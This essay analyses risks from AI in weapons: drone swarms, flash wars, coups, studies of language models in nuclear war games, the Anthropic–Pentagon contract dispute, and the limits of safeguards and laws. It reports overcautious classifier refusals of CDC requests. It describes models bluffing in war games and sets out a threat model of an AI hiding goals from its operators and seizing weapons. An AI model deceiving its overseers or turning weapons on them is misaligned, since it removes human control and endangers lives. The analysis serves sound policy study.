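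The war in Ukraine has settled part of this dispute in Russell's favour. Ukraine already buys drones by the million, so mass production is plausible, though soldiers use them mainly at the front. Jamming, one of the defences Scharre listed, does little against a drone that steers itself. Nets and guns still work, and according to the forum post, only a few of today's drones get past the defences. But stopping most drones isn't enough in a very large attack. A defence that stops 95% lets through one drone in an attack by 20, and 500 in an attack by 10,000.

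Scharre's doubts about supply have held up better. Russell (2022), in *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms*, worries less about stolen military weapons than about civilian drones that groups convert in very large numbers. O'Neill (2024), in *Assessing Autonomous Weapons as a Proliferation Risk*, a study for the British defence think tank RUSI, agrees that armed groups could build a minimally working autonomous weapon from commercial technology. O'Neill considers such weapons the most likely to spread, but often fragile and, individually, no great threat to a modern army. Even simple weapons could cause trouble in large numbers, but few groups have that many.

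The attacks so far have been small. In 2019, 25 drones and missiles got past Saudi air defences and damaged two oil facilities. Al-Qaeda had attacked one of them in 2006 with people and car bombs and failed to damage it. O'Neill treats the contrast as a sign of how fast the technology has spread. But Iranian forces reportedly helped with the 2019 attack and may have launched it, so it is better evidence of what a state can do. In a follow-up to the debate over the film, Scharre described an attack by 13 homemade drones on a Russian air base in Syria. Scharre expected larger attacks with more autonomy, but thought non-state groups were unlikely to reach the scale of a weapon of mass destruction.

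Commenters on the forum post object that a mass attack needs money, production, repeated testing and secrecy all at once. This seems to me the most serious objection. Intelligence services are fairly good at catching groups that have to coordinate, and terrorists have simpler ways to kill. State-backed groups could do more, but they also have more to lose from retaliation.

A language model wouldn't remove these limits, because it can't supply thousands of drones or keep a factory secret. It could help a small group with the software and with choosing victims. The drones in the film can look for a particular face or characteristic, so someone first has to decide whom to target. A language model could read a population's messages and list everyone who supports a certain movement. But Lavender reportedly scored almost everyone in Gaza without a language model, so even selective killing on a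 large scale may need only good data and narrow software.

### A war that escalates by itself

Scharre is much more worried about speed, and on the 80,000 Hours podcast compares automated armies to automated share trading, in which programs react to each other within milliseconds and have sometimes caused "flash crashes". Exchanges can halt trading when prices move too wildly, but armies have no similar way to pause the fighting, so a "flash war" could escalate before people could get control of it.

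Suppose two countries' drones face each other across a border, and each side's software answers any attack with one that is 20% larger. A false alarm sets off the first shot. After 20 responses, the attacks are 38 times as large as the first one. This takes most of a day if officers spend an hour approving each response, which gives either government time to phone the other, but less than four minutes if software responds in ten seconds. Each program only has to detect an attack, classify it and return fire, without malfunctioning or reasoning about anything. The Patriot's automatic mode already does this against missiles.

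Scharre expects automation on this scale to take decades and describes competition as the main pressure towards it. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States would respond if its rivals' machines made decisions faster, even if the decisions were bad.

The comparison with share trading has limits, because a trade is complete as soon as the computers agree on it, while a drone or missile still has to fly to its target, which gives people minutes that traders don't have. The example also assumes a rule that lets software launch a larger attack. Software allowed only to shoot down incoming weapons can make terrible mistakes, as the Patriot did, but it can't bomb the other side's airfields in reply. The danger therefore depends more on how much authority commanders give the software than on how clever it is. Navies and armies have had automated defences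 since at least the 1980s without a flash war, although Scharre notes that they have rarely used the automatic modes in combat.

Autonomous weapons could also gradually make war more likely. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, argue that leaders will find it politically easier to start a war if machines replace soldiers who might die. Small clashes between major powers would become more common, and any of them could escalate. This risk doesn't require superhuman AI, and it grows as the weapons improve, even if they kill fewer civilians in each war.

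General reasoning might help to prevent a flash war. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, knew that the system was new and might not work. He also thought that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radars had detected nothing. He thought there was about a 50% chance that the warning was real, but told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning. Scharre says that an automated system would have done whatever it was programmed to do.

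Petrov drew on knowledge about new technology and American strategy that did not come from sensors. Scharre's interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, suggested that a language model might have enough context to reason the same way. Researchers have tested something similar by having language models play national leaders in war games.

### What language models do in war games

The best-known early experiment is by Rivera and colleagues (2024). In each game, one of five language models played all eight countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack (Elbaum and Panter, *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, 2025). Every model escalated at first, none de-escalated over the course of a game, and the jumps in escalation followed no predictable pattern. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*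 (2026) reports that peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, that nuclear attacks were rare, and that a 2025 study found similar results with 12 newer models.

Elbaum and Panter ran a simplified version of the game with a small open-weight model and found that the model's behaviour was easy to change. The game gives each action a score, from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. Making the model's output less random cut the average score by 48%. Asking the model to think about ways to de-escalate before acting cut the score by 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76, and ended nuclear attacks.

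The paper concludes that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Ten games per setting with one small model are not enough evidence for that, and the study didn't measure whether the calmer countries still achieved their aims. The result is also less reassuring than it sounds, because if a request of fewer than 50 words can more than halve escalation, a careless or aggressive request might increase it just as easily.

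The results in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) were much more alarming. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention, and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95%). The models never chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. When one side took nuclear action, including threats, the other backed down only 25% of the time.

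GPT-5.2 was far more aggressive in games with a deadline. In open-ended games, it crossed the threshold to tactical nuclear use only 17% of the time and lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, it crossed the threshold every time and won 75% of games. A developer who tested it only without deadlines would have thought it very cautious. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

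The game also simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a player's chosen action with a more extreme one, and the opponent couldn't tell that it was an accident. Players reached all-out nuclear war three times in the tournament. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and GPT-5.2 got there twice because an accident pushed an already extreme choice to the top of the scale.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, language models almost never chose nuclear attack. Eight models gave about 380,000 answers to multiple-choice questions about 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear attack in less than 2% of its answers and nuclear threats in 8% to 22%. The choices depended more on which country the model was advising than on added sentences about threats to that country's survival and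 nuclear options. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or attack 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that some of this difference may reflect the countries' real nuclear policies.

Part of the gap between the two studies comes from the number of decisions in each of Payne's games. The games averaged about 16 turns, so the two players made roughly 31 decisions per game. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear attack, nearly half of the games would include one. The rest probably comes from Payne's set-up, in which the opponent fights back and some storylines warn that the country will lose its allies if it backs down. Neither study gave the same task to human experts for comparison, but Payne cites an earlier US–China war game in which language models were significantly more aggressive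 than national security experts.

It is hard to say where the escalation comes from, a question League and Dawson (2026) raise in the title of *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* Matlin (2026), in *Position*, notes that in open-ended games a language model may decide both what a country attempts and what happens as a result. A game could therefore turn violent because of how the model decides outcomes, even if the countries' choices are fairly restrained. Matlin thinks no such game should inform military planning without an auditable safety case, meaning a documented argument that the game is safe to rely on.

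The models' inconsistency may be the most worrying result for someone in Petrov's position. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24% of them, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A language model might have recognised the false alarm in 1983, but these results are no reason to count on it. Newer models may be more consistent.

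Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A language model could still influence those decisions as an adviser. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) warn that current AI could speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis. That risk involves language models and remains even if a person makes the final decision.

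### Seizing power without soldiers' consent

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that anyone seizing power has always needed many people to cooperate, and that advanced AI could remove this check by replacing those people. They worry about AI systems built to be loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties, and a few people gaining exclusive access to the most capable systems. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also see weapons that replace troops on the ground as a threat to representative government, and add that journalists and civilian overseers would find it harder to learn what those weapons had done.

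Narrow machines could carry out some of the tasks in a coup, such as guarding a parliament building, following vehicles, or firing on anyone who enters a square. Using drones with person detectors instead of soldiers would also remove the possibility that soldiers refuse to shoot at a crowd that includes their neighbours.

To hold a country, the new rulers have to do much more than guard buildings. They have to find out who is organising against them, keep power stations and hospitals running, collect taxes, and persuade or frighten officials into coming to work. O'Neill expects autonomous weapons to struggle to replace people in counterinsurgency, which is the closest military equivalent. A scoring program could list suspected opponents, but it couldn't negotiate with a striking union or notice that a provincial governor was stalling. The rulers would need many willing people, or AI with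 very general abilities, to do all this work. A language model could already help by reading reports and drafting orders, though that is far from running a country.

Machines could still make a coup easier by reducing the number of people who have to agree to it. Suppose each person in the plot has a 1% chance of exposing it, independently of the others. The chance that a plot of *n* people stays secret is 0.99^*n*, which is 90% for 10 people, 37% for 100 and less than 1% for 500. Exposure doesn't always stop a real plot, but replacing even some of the participants with machines would make exposure less likely.

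The idea of a coup by machines is weakest on maintenance, because drones need people to charge, repair and arm them, and those people can refuse just as soldiers can. Many dictators already have enough loyal soldiers, so machines would make the most difference to a leader with almost enough support.

General reasoning could also hinder coup plotters. Well-known language models have rejected military orders in tests, and a model that does so might refuse to help with a coup, whereas a narrow drone cannot recognize that one is happening. But this protection would last only as long as nobody with access to the model could train the refusals away.

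### An AI system that turns weapons on its operators

An AI system that deliberately used weapons against its operators would have to form a goal that they didn't intend, work out that they were an obstacle to it, hide this from them, gain control of weapons and adapt when people fought back. No tank detector or flight controller can do any of these things. Weapons have long killed people on their own side by mistake, but that doesn't require these abilities. The Patriot missile batteries that shot down two coalition aircraft in 2003 weren't pursuing a goal, and would have done nothing to stop their crews from switching them off.

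The weapons could be simple. If an AI system could use the ordinary guided drones or missiles that armies have already deployed, it would only have to supply the plan. It wouldn't need robots that build other robots and launch them on their own, which Scharre told the Council on Foreign Relations were not a near-term prospect. It might not even need direct control of the weapons, because a decision-support system could put false targets on a list and hurried officers might approve them.

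There is some evidence that language models can deceive. In Payne's games, Claude Sonnet 4's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time when the stakes were low. Once it had escalated towards nuclear use, it went further than it had announced in 60% to 70% of its actions. But the rules allowed bluffing, and the model was deceiving an opponent, as many human players would. These results don't show that it would deceive the people who run it, or that it has goals of its own to hide.

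Sceptics can also point out that people control most of what such a system would need. They decide which networks it can reach and whether a weapon will accept its commands, and they load and launch most weapons by hand. A drone that dives into its target can be used only once, so an AI system that took over a stock of them would soon run out unless people kept supplying more. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI system could win a long war this way. The argument is weaker against the possibility of a single devastating attack, and it gets weaker as armies connect more weapons to a common command program.

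The substitution test gives a mixed result here. Skilled human intruders might also take over a country's weapons, so the language model isn't necessary for the damage. But a foreign government has to consider retaliation, and its agents don't usually have the target's permission to work inside the command system. If the danger is that an army's own software acts against it, no narrow system can replace the language model.

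The table sorts the four outcomes by the abilities they require.

| Outcome | What narrow software can already do | What takes general reasoning, by people or a model | What limits it most today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass drone attack | Recognise people, fly to them and strike | Little for random killing; choosing victims by their beliefs may take more | Supply, secrecy and defences |
| Flash war | Detect, classify and return fire within seconds | Nothing to start it; recognising a false alarm or agreeing to stop does | How much authority armies give to software |
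| Seizure of power | Guard places, track people and fire on crowds | Governing, negotiating and finding hidden opponents | The number of people who must still cooperate |
| AI turning weapons on its operators | Carry out the strikes | Forming a goal, hiding it, gaining control and adapting to resistance | Access to weapons, and people who load and launch them |

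## Limits placed on language models: company contracts, safeguards and compute thresholds

Companies that make large language models can refuse to sell them for certain uses, block certain requests and ban certain customers. Lawmakers can set requirements for anyone who trains a very large model. These limits don't affect a drone that flies on a small neural network and ordinary control software, so they can reduce only the danger that depends on a large model.

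### The two uses Anthropic refused

In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over whether a company can restrict how the military uses its model. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon had been using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers, since March 2025. Anthropic allowed these customers some uses it doesn't allow others, including offensive cyber operations, but its terms had always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

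In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a term that permitted "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" term into all its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers that might expose the military to spying or sabotage. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

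Amodei (2026) refused a day before the deadline in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He pointed out that the two threats contradict each other, since one implies that Claude endangers national security and the other that Claude is essential to it.

He objects to mass surveillance on principle, because AI can combine scattered records that the government may legally buy without a warrant into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He thinks fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but objects to them because he thinks today's frontier models are not reliable enough to power them and cannot match the judgement of trained troops. He says Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable, but the Pentagon did not accept.

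NAVER's drone tests offer some support for the claim about reliability, since systems with a language model in command sometimes misread numbers or added them incorrectly. But the claim applies only to frontier models, and would no longer hold if they became reliable enough. It doesn't cover narrow software, so an army can put a tank detector on a drone without breaking an agreement with Anthropic, as long as the drone doesn't use Claude.

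### The Pentagon's reasons

The Pentagon mainly argues that a supplier should not have a veto over lawful military operations. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, made the case in a memo summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael cited Anthropic's ability to change Claude's guardrails and weights (the numbers that make up the model). He also cited an Anthropic executive's questioning of a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which media reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Michael wrote that this raised concern that Anthropic might make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that he had misunderstood the episode.

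The America First Policy Institute supports the Pentagon's position. Writing for the institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) similarly argues that a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of essential software creates uncertainty for the people who have to rely on it.

That seems to me a good reason to choose another supplier, but a much weaker reason to punish Anthropic, which is what the courts had to consider. An army has to know before a battle what its software will do, and the company itself offered to help the Pentagon move to a competitor.

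### Two laws, two courts, two answers

On 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including non-military business. He formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days.

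Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for publicly criticising it, and had no real basis for thinking Anthropic would sabotage its own model. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI. Lin struck down the designation under the first law and blocked the federal ban and the order to contractors, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) recounts.

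On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. That law defines supply chain risk more broadly, and includes the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product so that it fails to do its job. The majority held that a supplier can do this even with good intentions. It also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI safety. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, read "manipulate" as requiring deception and warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

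The two courts also emphasised different facts about how much control a company keeps once a military has its model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described Anthropic's limits as purely contractual. The company had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. The D.C. Circuit's majority replied that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon can't use an old version indefinitely.

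Both descriptions seem right. Anthropic could not have stopped Claude from helping with an imminent strike, but it could make a later version more likely to refuse. Until then, Anthropic's restrictions work only if the army follows them or someone reports a breach.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing what the Pentagon asks, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

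Michael said on 10 September that about 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved off Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). Maven had switched months earlier. By October the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools altogether, according to BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes early use of other frontier models adapted for the military.

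The Pentagon needed about seven months to replace Claude. Anthropic's refusal deprived it of a model that Hegseth had praised, but it could still get language models from other companies. A refusal by every leading company would have mattered far more, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling gives the others a reason not to refuse.

### Would keeping a model in the cloud keep it out of weapons?

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day of the ban. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines", one of which rules out using its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The company says it is confident that this cannot happen, partly because the Pentagon can use its models only in the cloud. It argues that powering a fully autonomous weapon would require "edge deployment", which means running the model on the weapon or on other equipment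 in the field.

This argument holds for the last part of an attack, when a drone may have lost its link or may not have time to wait for a reply.

A weapon can be autonomous without carrying the language model used to help choose its targets. In Scout AI's demonstration, a large model planned the attack and smaller models on the vehicles carried it out. Suppose a large model in the cloud reads a day's intelligence reports and writes a description of the vehicles to attack. The drones receive this description before launch, lose contact, and attack whatever their onboard software matches to it. No person approves the individual targets, so the drones are autonomous weapons, and the cloud model's description helped determine what they hit.

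With a working link, a language model can even steer a drone. In NAVER's tests, Gemini 3.7 Flash, which customers reach over the internet, steered a real drone to stationary targets, though not to moving ones. Jamming the link would have stopped it completely. A language model available only through the cloud is therefore poorly suited to steering a drone, but it can still plan.

The contract is also narrower than the red line. The wording OpenAI has published bars the Pentagon from using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. If no rule requires human control in a given case, the clause doesn't forbid anything. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so the Pentagon could not loosen the limit by changing its policy. That may be so, but the published clause on human control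 has no date. A separate sentence about testing does cite the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons with a date.

A better argument for the cloud is that OpenAI can monitor how its models are used there. It runs its own classifiers, programs that check what goes into and comes out of a model, and some of its staff with security clearances stay involved. Anthropic had no comparable view of how Claude Gov was used. How much the monitoring helps depends on whether the classifiers recognise a request as weapons work, and in Vals AI's tests of commercial models, no company's filters blocked any of the requests. A request to summarise reports about vehicles would be harder to recognise as weapons work than the requests in those tests.

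OpenAI could end the contract if it detected a breach, but doing so has become riskier since the D.C. Circuit's ruling. The Pentagon complained that Anthropic could make the software fail by altering Claude's guardrails. OpenAI advertises "full discretion" over its safeguards and updates its classifiers while the Pentagon is using the models, so the majority's definition seems to fit OpenAI at least as well. The Pentagon has not made this complaint about OpenAI and may never do so while the two agree, but this kind of safeguard matters only when they disagree.

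### Blocking requests and banning customers

Companies can restrict ordinary customers without relying on contracts, by training a model to refuse, running classifiers that block requests as they arrive, and closing accounts. The commercial version of Claude has all of these safeguards. On Claude Gov, the monitoring program only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see, and it cannot block anything. Anthropic therefore has much less control over an army's use of Claude than over an ordinary customer's.

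Anthropic added classifiers to detect weapons development after it caught people using Claude for that purpose. It expects them to be imperfect because the same engineering has civilian uses. A program that keeps a camera pointed at a moving vehicle could be used by a film crew or a bomber, so the classifiers may miss some weapons projects and block some legitimate work. A similar kind of overblocking occurred in public health in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners arranged suitable access.

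In January 2025, videos spread online of an engineer's motorised rifle mount that aimed and fired in response to spoken instructions, which ChatGPT interpreted. OpenAI cut off the engineer's access for breaking its rules on weapons, in its best-known ban of this kind. In the videos, a person told the mount where to shoot, so it was not an autonomous weapon. It also didn't depend much on ChatGPT, because older speech-recognition software can handle a short list of fixed commands and the motors would respond to its signals in the same way. The ban enforced a rule and probably discouraged imitators, but ChatGPT was the easiest part of the device to replace.

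Bans and classifiers do not restrict open-weight models, which weakens these limits more for some tasks than for others. The table compares the open-weight Kimi K3 with the best Claude model on four of Anthropic's tests. The first two tests took place in simulation.

| Task | Best Claude model | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting a vehicle at road speed | 47% of launches | 1.6% of launches |
| Dropping a weight within five metres of a moving target | 77% of flights | 53% of flights |
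| Placing a photograph within one kilometre of where someone took it | 24% of photographs | 17% of photographs |
| Locating a person's home from a week of their posts | Typically 20 km off | Typically 26 km off |

Being blocked by Anthropic is a large setback for someone who wants software that hits moving vehicles, but a much smaller one for someone who wants software that finds people, because the open-weight model is nearly as good at that. Anthropic expects open models to catch up eventually, so its safeguards may mostly delay these uses. The delay is still useful if governments and possible victims use it to prepare.

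Some of the most capable users would never ask a provider for access. Anthropic quotes Amodei's warning that the most dangerous model may be one that someone trains in secret and gives only to China's army and security ministry. Only the developer and the army that wanted the model could then impose safeguards.

### Compute thresholds and small networks

A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a law applies to a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Its developer then has to evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10^26 operations.

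Training the networks that guide weapons takes far fewer operations than either threshold. *ImageNet Training in Minutes* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) puts the training of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, at 10^18 operations. Swift is a useful comparison for control networks. Kaufmann and colleagues trained it in 50 minutes on one workstation, whose graphics card can perform about 3.6 × 10^13 ordinary operations a second. Even at full speed for all 3,000 seconds, the card would have performed about 10^17 operations.

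| | Operations | Compared with the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York thresholds | 10^26 | 10 times as many |
| EU threshold for systemic risk | 10^25 | The same |
| Training ResNet-50, an image classifier | 10^18 | One ten-millionth |
| Training Swift's control network | About 10^17 at most | One hundred-millionth |

The EU threshold is about ten million times the computation used to train the image classifier, and the American thresholds are about a hundred million times that amount. For the racing network, the multiple is at least a hundred million for the EU threshold and a billion for the American ones.

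Lowering the threshold would not solve this. The same graphics card could do 10^18 operations in about eight hours, so a threshold low enough to cover ResNet-50 would also cover students who leave a gaming computer running overnight. A threshold also can't separate networks by purpose, because a network that recognises trucks takes the same amount of computation to train whether it counts traffic or picks targets.

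Compute thresholds can also fail to cover language models used in weapons. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters, the size of Scout AI's planner, would reach 10^25 operations after about 17 trillion tokens. Large developers train on that much text, so such a model could be above or below the threshold. A model with ten billion parameters, like the ones on Scout AI's vehicles, would need about 170 trillion tokens, so it would probably stay below the threshold even though it is used in an attack.

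Compute thresholds are a rough way of finding models with unusually broad abilities. Lawmakers did not write them to control drones, so it would be unfair to say the thresholds fail because they miss drones. Among large-scale dangers, they are better suited to an AI system that turns weapons on its operators than to a mass drone attack, which needs hardly any general reasoning.

These laws don't cover an army's use of a model either, even if the model crosses a compute threshold. Constantin notes that the EU Act excludes AI systems put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A European company that refused a military use would therefore have only its contract to rely on, as Anthropic did. Because of the word "exclusively", a developer that also sells its model to civilians probably still has duties under the Act for that model, but those duties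 would not restrict what an army did with it. California's law has a similar gap, because its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out lawful activity by the federal government.

### What the limits cover at each entry point

Anthropic's terms and OpenAI's cloud-only access both restrict the use of the companies' best models inside weapon systems. Armies can instead use small detectors, retrain an open-weight model as they please, or buy from a company such as Scout AI that builds models for combat.

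Classifiers and bans can stop ordinary customers from using the strongest models to write a weapon's software, which probably matters most to small groups without good engineers. Neither these measures nor keeping the model in the cloud stops anyone from using code that a model has already written.

These limits restrict armies' choice of targets the least. Anthropic refused mass surveillance of Americans, but in his statement Amodei supported foreign intelligence work and listed operational planning among Claude's military uses. Neither of his two exceptions would have prevented Claude from helping Maven rank targets in Iran. OpenAI has a red line against high-stakes automated decisions, but its published contract applies this only to decisions that existing rules require a person to approve. An officer could satisfy that requirement by glancing at each target and approving it. The limits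 therefore leave out one of the uses where a language model adds the most, because armies have no good narrow substitute for it when they need to read thousands of reports and messages.

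## Rules on functions and parts: the UN talks, US policy and export controls

Company terms and compute thresholds apply only to large models, so a government that wants to limit a drone with a small detector has to regulate something else, such as what the weapon does, what it attacks, how long a person has to approve the attack, or the parts inside it. Most of these rules need a definition of an autonomous weapon, and governments have proposed definitions that range from broad enough to cover a weapon from the 1980s to so narrow that they may not cover any existing weapon.

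### Five definitions

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states that already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026, a group of governmental experts (GGE) drafted elements of a possible agreement. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the December draft, defines a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, uses almost the same definition, a weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Both definitions depend on what the weapon does, and neither requires AI.

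Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* lists the word "identify" among the most debated issues at a session in 2025, and some delegates feared it would narrow the definition. A state might have argued, for instance, that the Harpy doesn't identify anything because people chose the radar signals in its library. According to *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, the chair restored the word after an earlier draft had left it out, and added a paragraph to address this concern. Under that paragraph, a weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator sets the parameters of its targets.

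On 4 September 2026, hours before the group adopted its final report, its chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said the final definition depends on what a weapon "is capable of", according to a United Nations transcript. He said the group had not adopted proposals based on the weapon's purpose. People have selected the target if they choose a particular enemy formation for the weapon to attack, but if they choose only a class, such as tanks, and the software decides which tanks to attack, the weapon is autonomous.

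China's definition is far narrower. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, China listed five features of a lethal autonomous weapon: it can kill, no person controls it at any point in its task, nobody can stop it once it has started, it attacks regardless of conditions and targets, and it can learn from its surroundings and expand its abilities beyond what people expect. Simmons-Edler and colleagues object to tests like the last one because they exclude most weapons already in use.

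British military doctrine from 2011 called a system "autonomous" only if it was capable of "understanding higher-level intent and direction". A House of Lords committee complained in 2018 that this definition differed from those of most other governments.

The table applies each definition to four systems. The last row gives the criteria that Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose for extra oversight.

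| Definition | What it depends on | Harpy | Ukrainian guidance module | Scout AI's system | Maven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN experts (GGE on LAWS) | Ability to select and attack targets without an operator | Yes | No, the pilot marks the target | Yes, if it can choose any vehicle that fits a description | No, people approve the targets |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Almost the same | Yes | No | Probably, for the same reason | No |
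| China, 2018 | All five features together | No | No | No | No |
| Britain, 2011 | Understanding of higher-level intent | No | No | Arguably | No |
| Simmons-Edler and colleagues | Machine learning that contributes to lethal decisions | No | Probably | Yes | Yes |

A ban based on China's definition would not cover any of the four systems. Britain's definition is the only one that depends on something like general reasoning. It might cover Scout AI's program, which turns a commander's sentence into a plan, but not the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia.

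The same weapon can also fall into different categories under the UN and US definitions. In den Bosch's reading is that Scout AI's system is autonomous even when a commander orders it to attack one particular truck, because it could also choose a target from a description. Classification under the US directive depends more on intention. A weapon is semi-autonomous if its makers intend it to attack only targets that an operator has selected.

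A rule based on capability is hard to verify, because two drones can look identical and differ only in whether their software can choose a target. An inspector would need to examine the software, but Türkiye has said on record that nothing in the UN report should require states to share source code or training data.

### What the US directive requires

Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban any weapon. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive exempts from this review some supervised systems that defend bases and ships against attacks too fast for people to handle, a description that fits the Patriot. It does not apply to mines.

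Supporters of this approach consider it more practical than requiring a person to control every attack, especially when events move too fast or a swarm is too large for a person to follow. Simmons-Edler and colleagues reply that the directive gives too little guidance on software that changes. It requires another review after a "substantial" update but does not define "substantial". A Ukrainian developer may retrain a detector whenever the enemy changes its camouflage, and would need to know whether each new version requires a review.

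The reviews take place inside the Pentagon, so outsiders can't easily check them. The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive without asking Congress. American policy is moving towards faster adoption. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* notes that President Trump promised American dominance in autonomous weapons in his 2025 security strategy.

### Separate rules for machine learning

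Simmons-Edler and colleagues want extra oversight for military systems that meet two criteria. First, the system needs machine learning to work, and this brings risks such as misidentified targets or worse performance in unfamiliar places. Second, the machine learning contributes to decisions about lethal force, even if a person only uses its output as advice. The criteria cover Maven and Lavender, which the UN and US definitions leave out. Covering them is a large advantage because software that draws up target lists can contribute to thousands of strikes.

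The main argument for separate rules is that learned software can fail without warning. In ARI's example, a model trained on overhead images of Houston would not do well on images of Russia or Germany, but might still assign high confidence to its wrong answers. When the Patriot shot down friendly aircraft, engineers could at least trace the rules it had followed.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose a voluntary consortium of states that would agree on tests, such as measuring how far a system's performance falls in a new environment. Each government would test its own weapons with its own staff, so it wouldn't have to reveal secrets. They also want to ban AI from making nuclear launch decisions and from giving orders to human soldiers.

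The case for technology-neutral rules is that a victim is in the same danger whichever method the weapon uses. Suppose two drones attack propane tanks, one using a neural network and the other comparing camera images with a stored picture. The separate rules would cover only the first. Developers could also argue over whether a weapon needed machine learning to work. And a definition based on today's methods may soon be out of date. In den Bosch told a preparatory meeting that the UN group wanted one that would "withstand the test of time" (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*).

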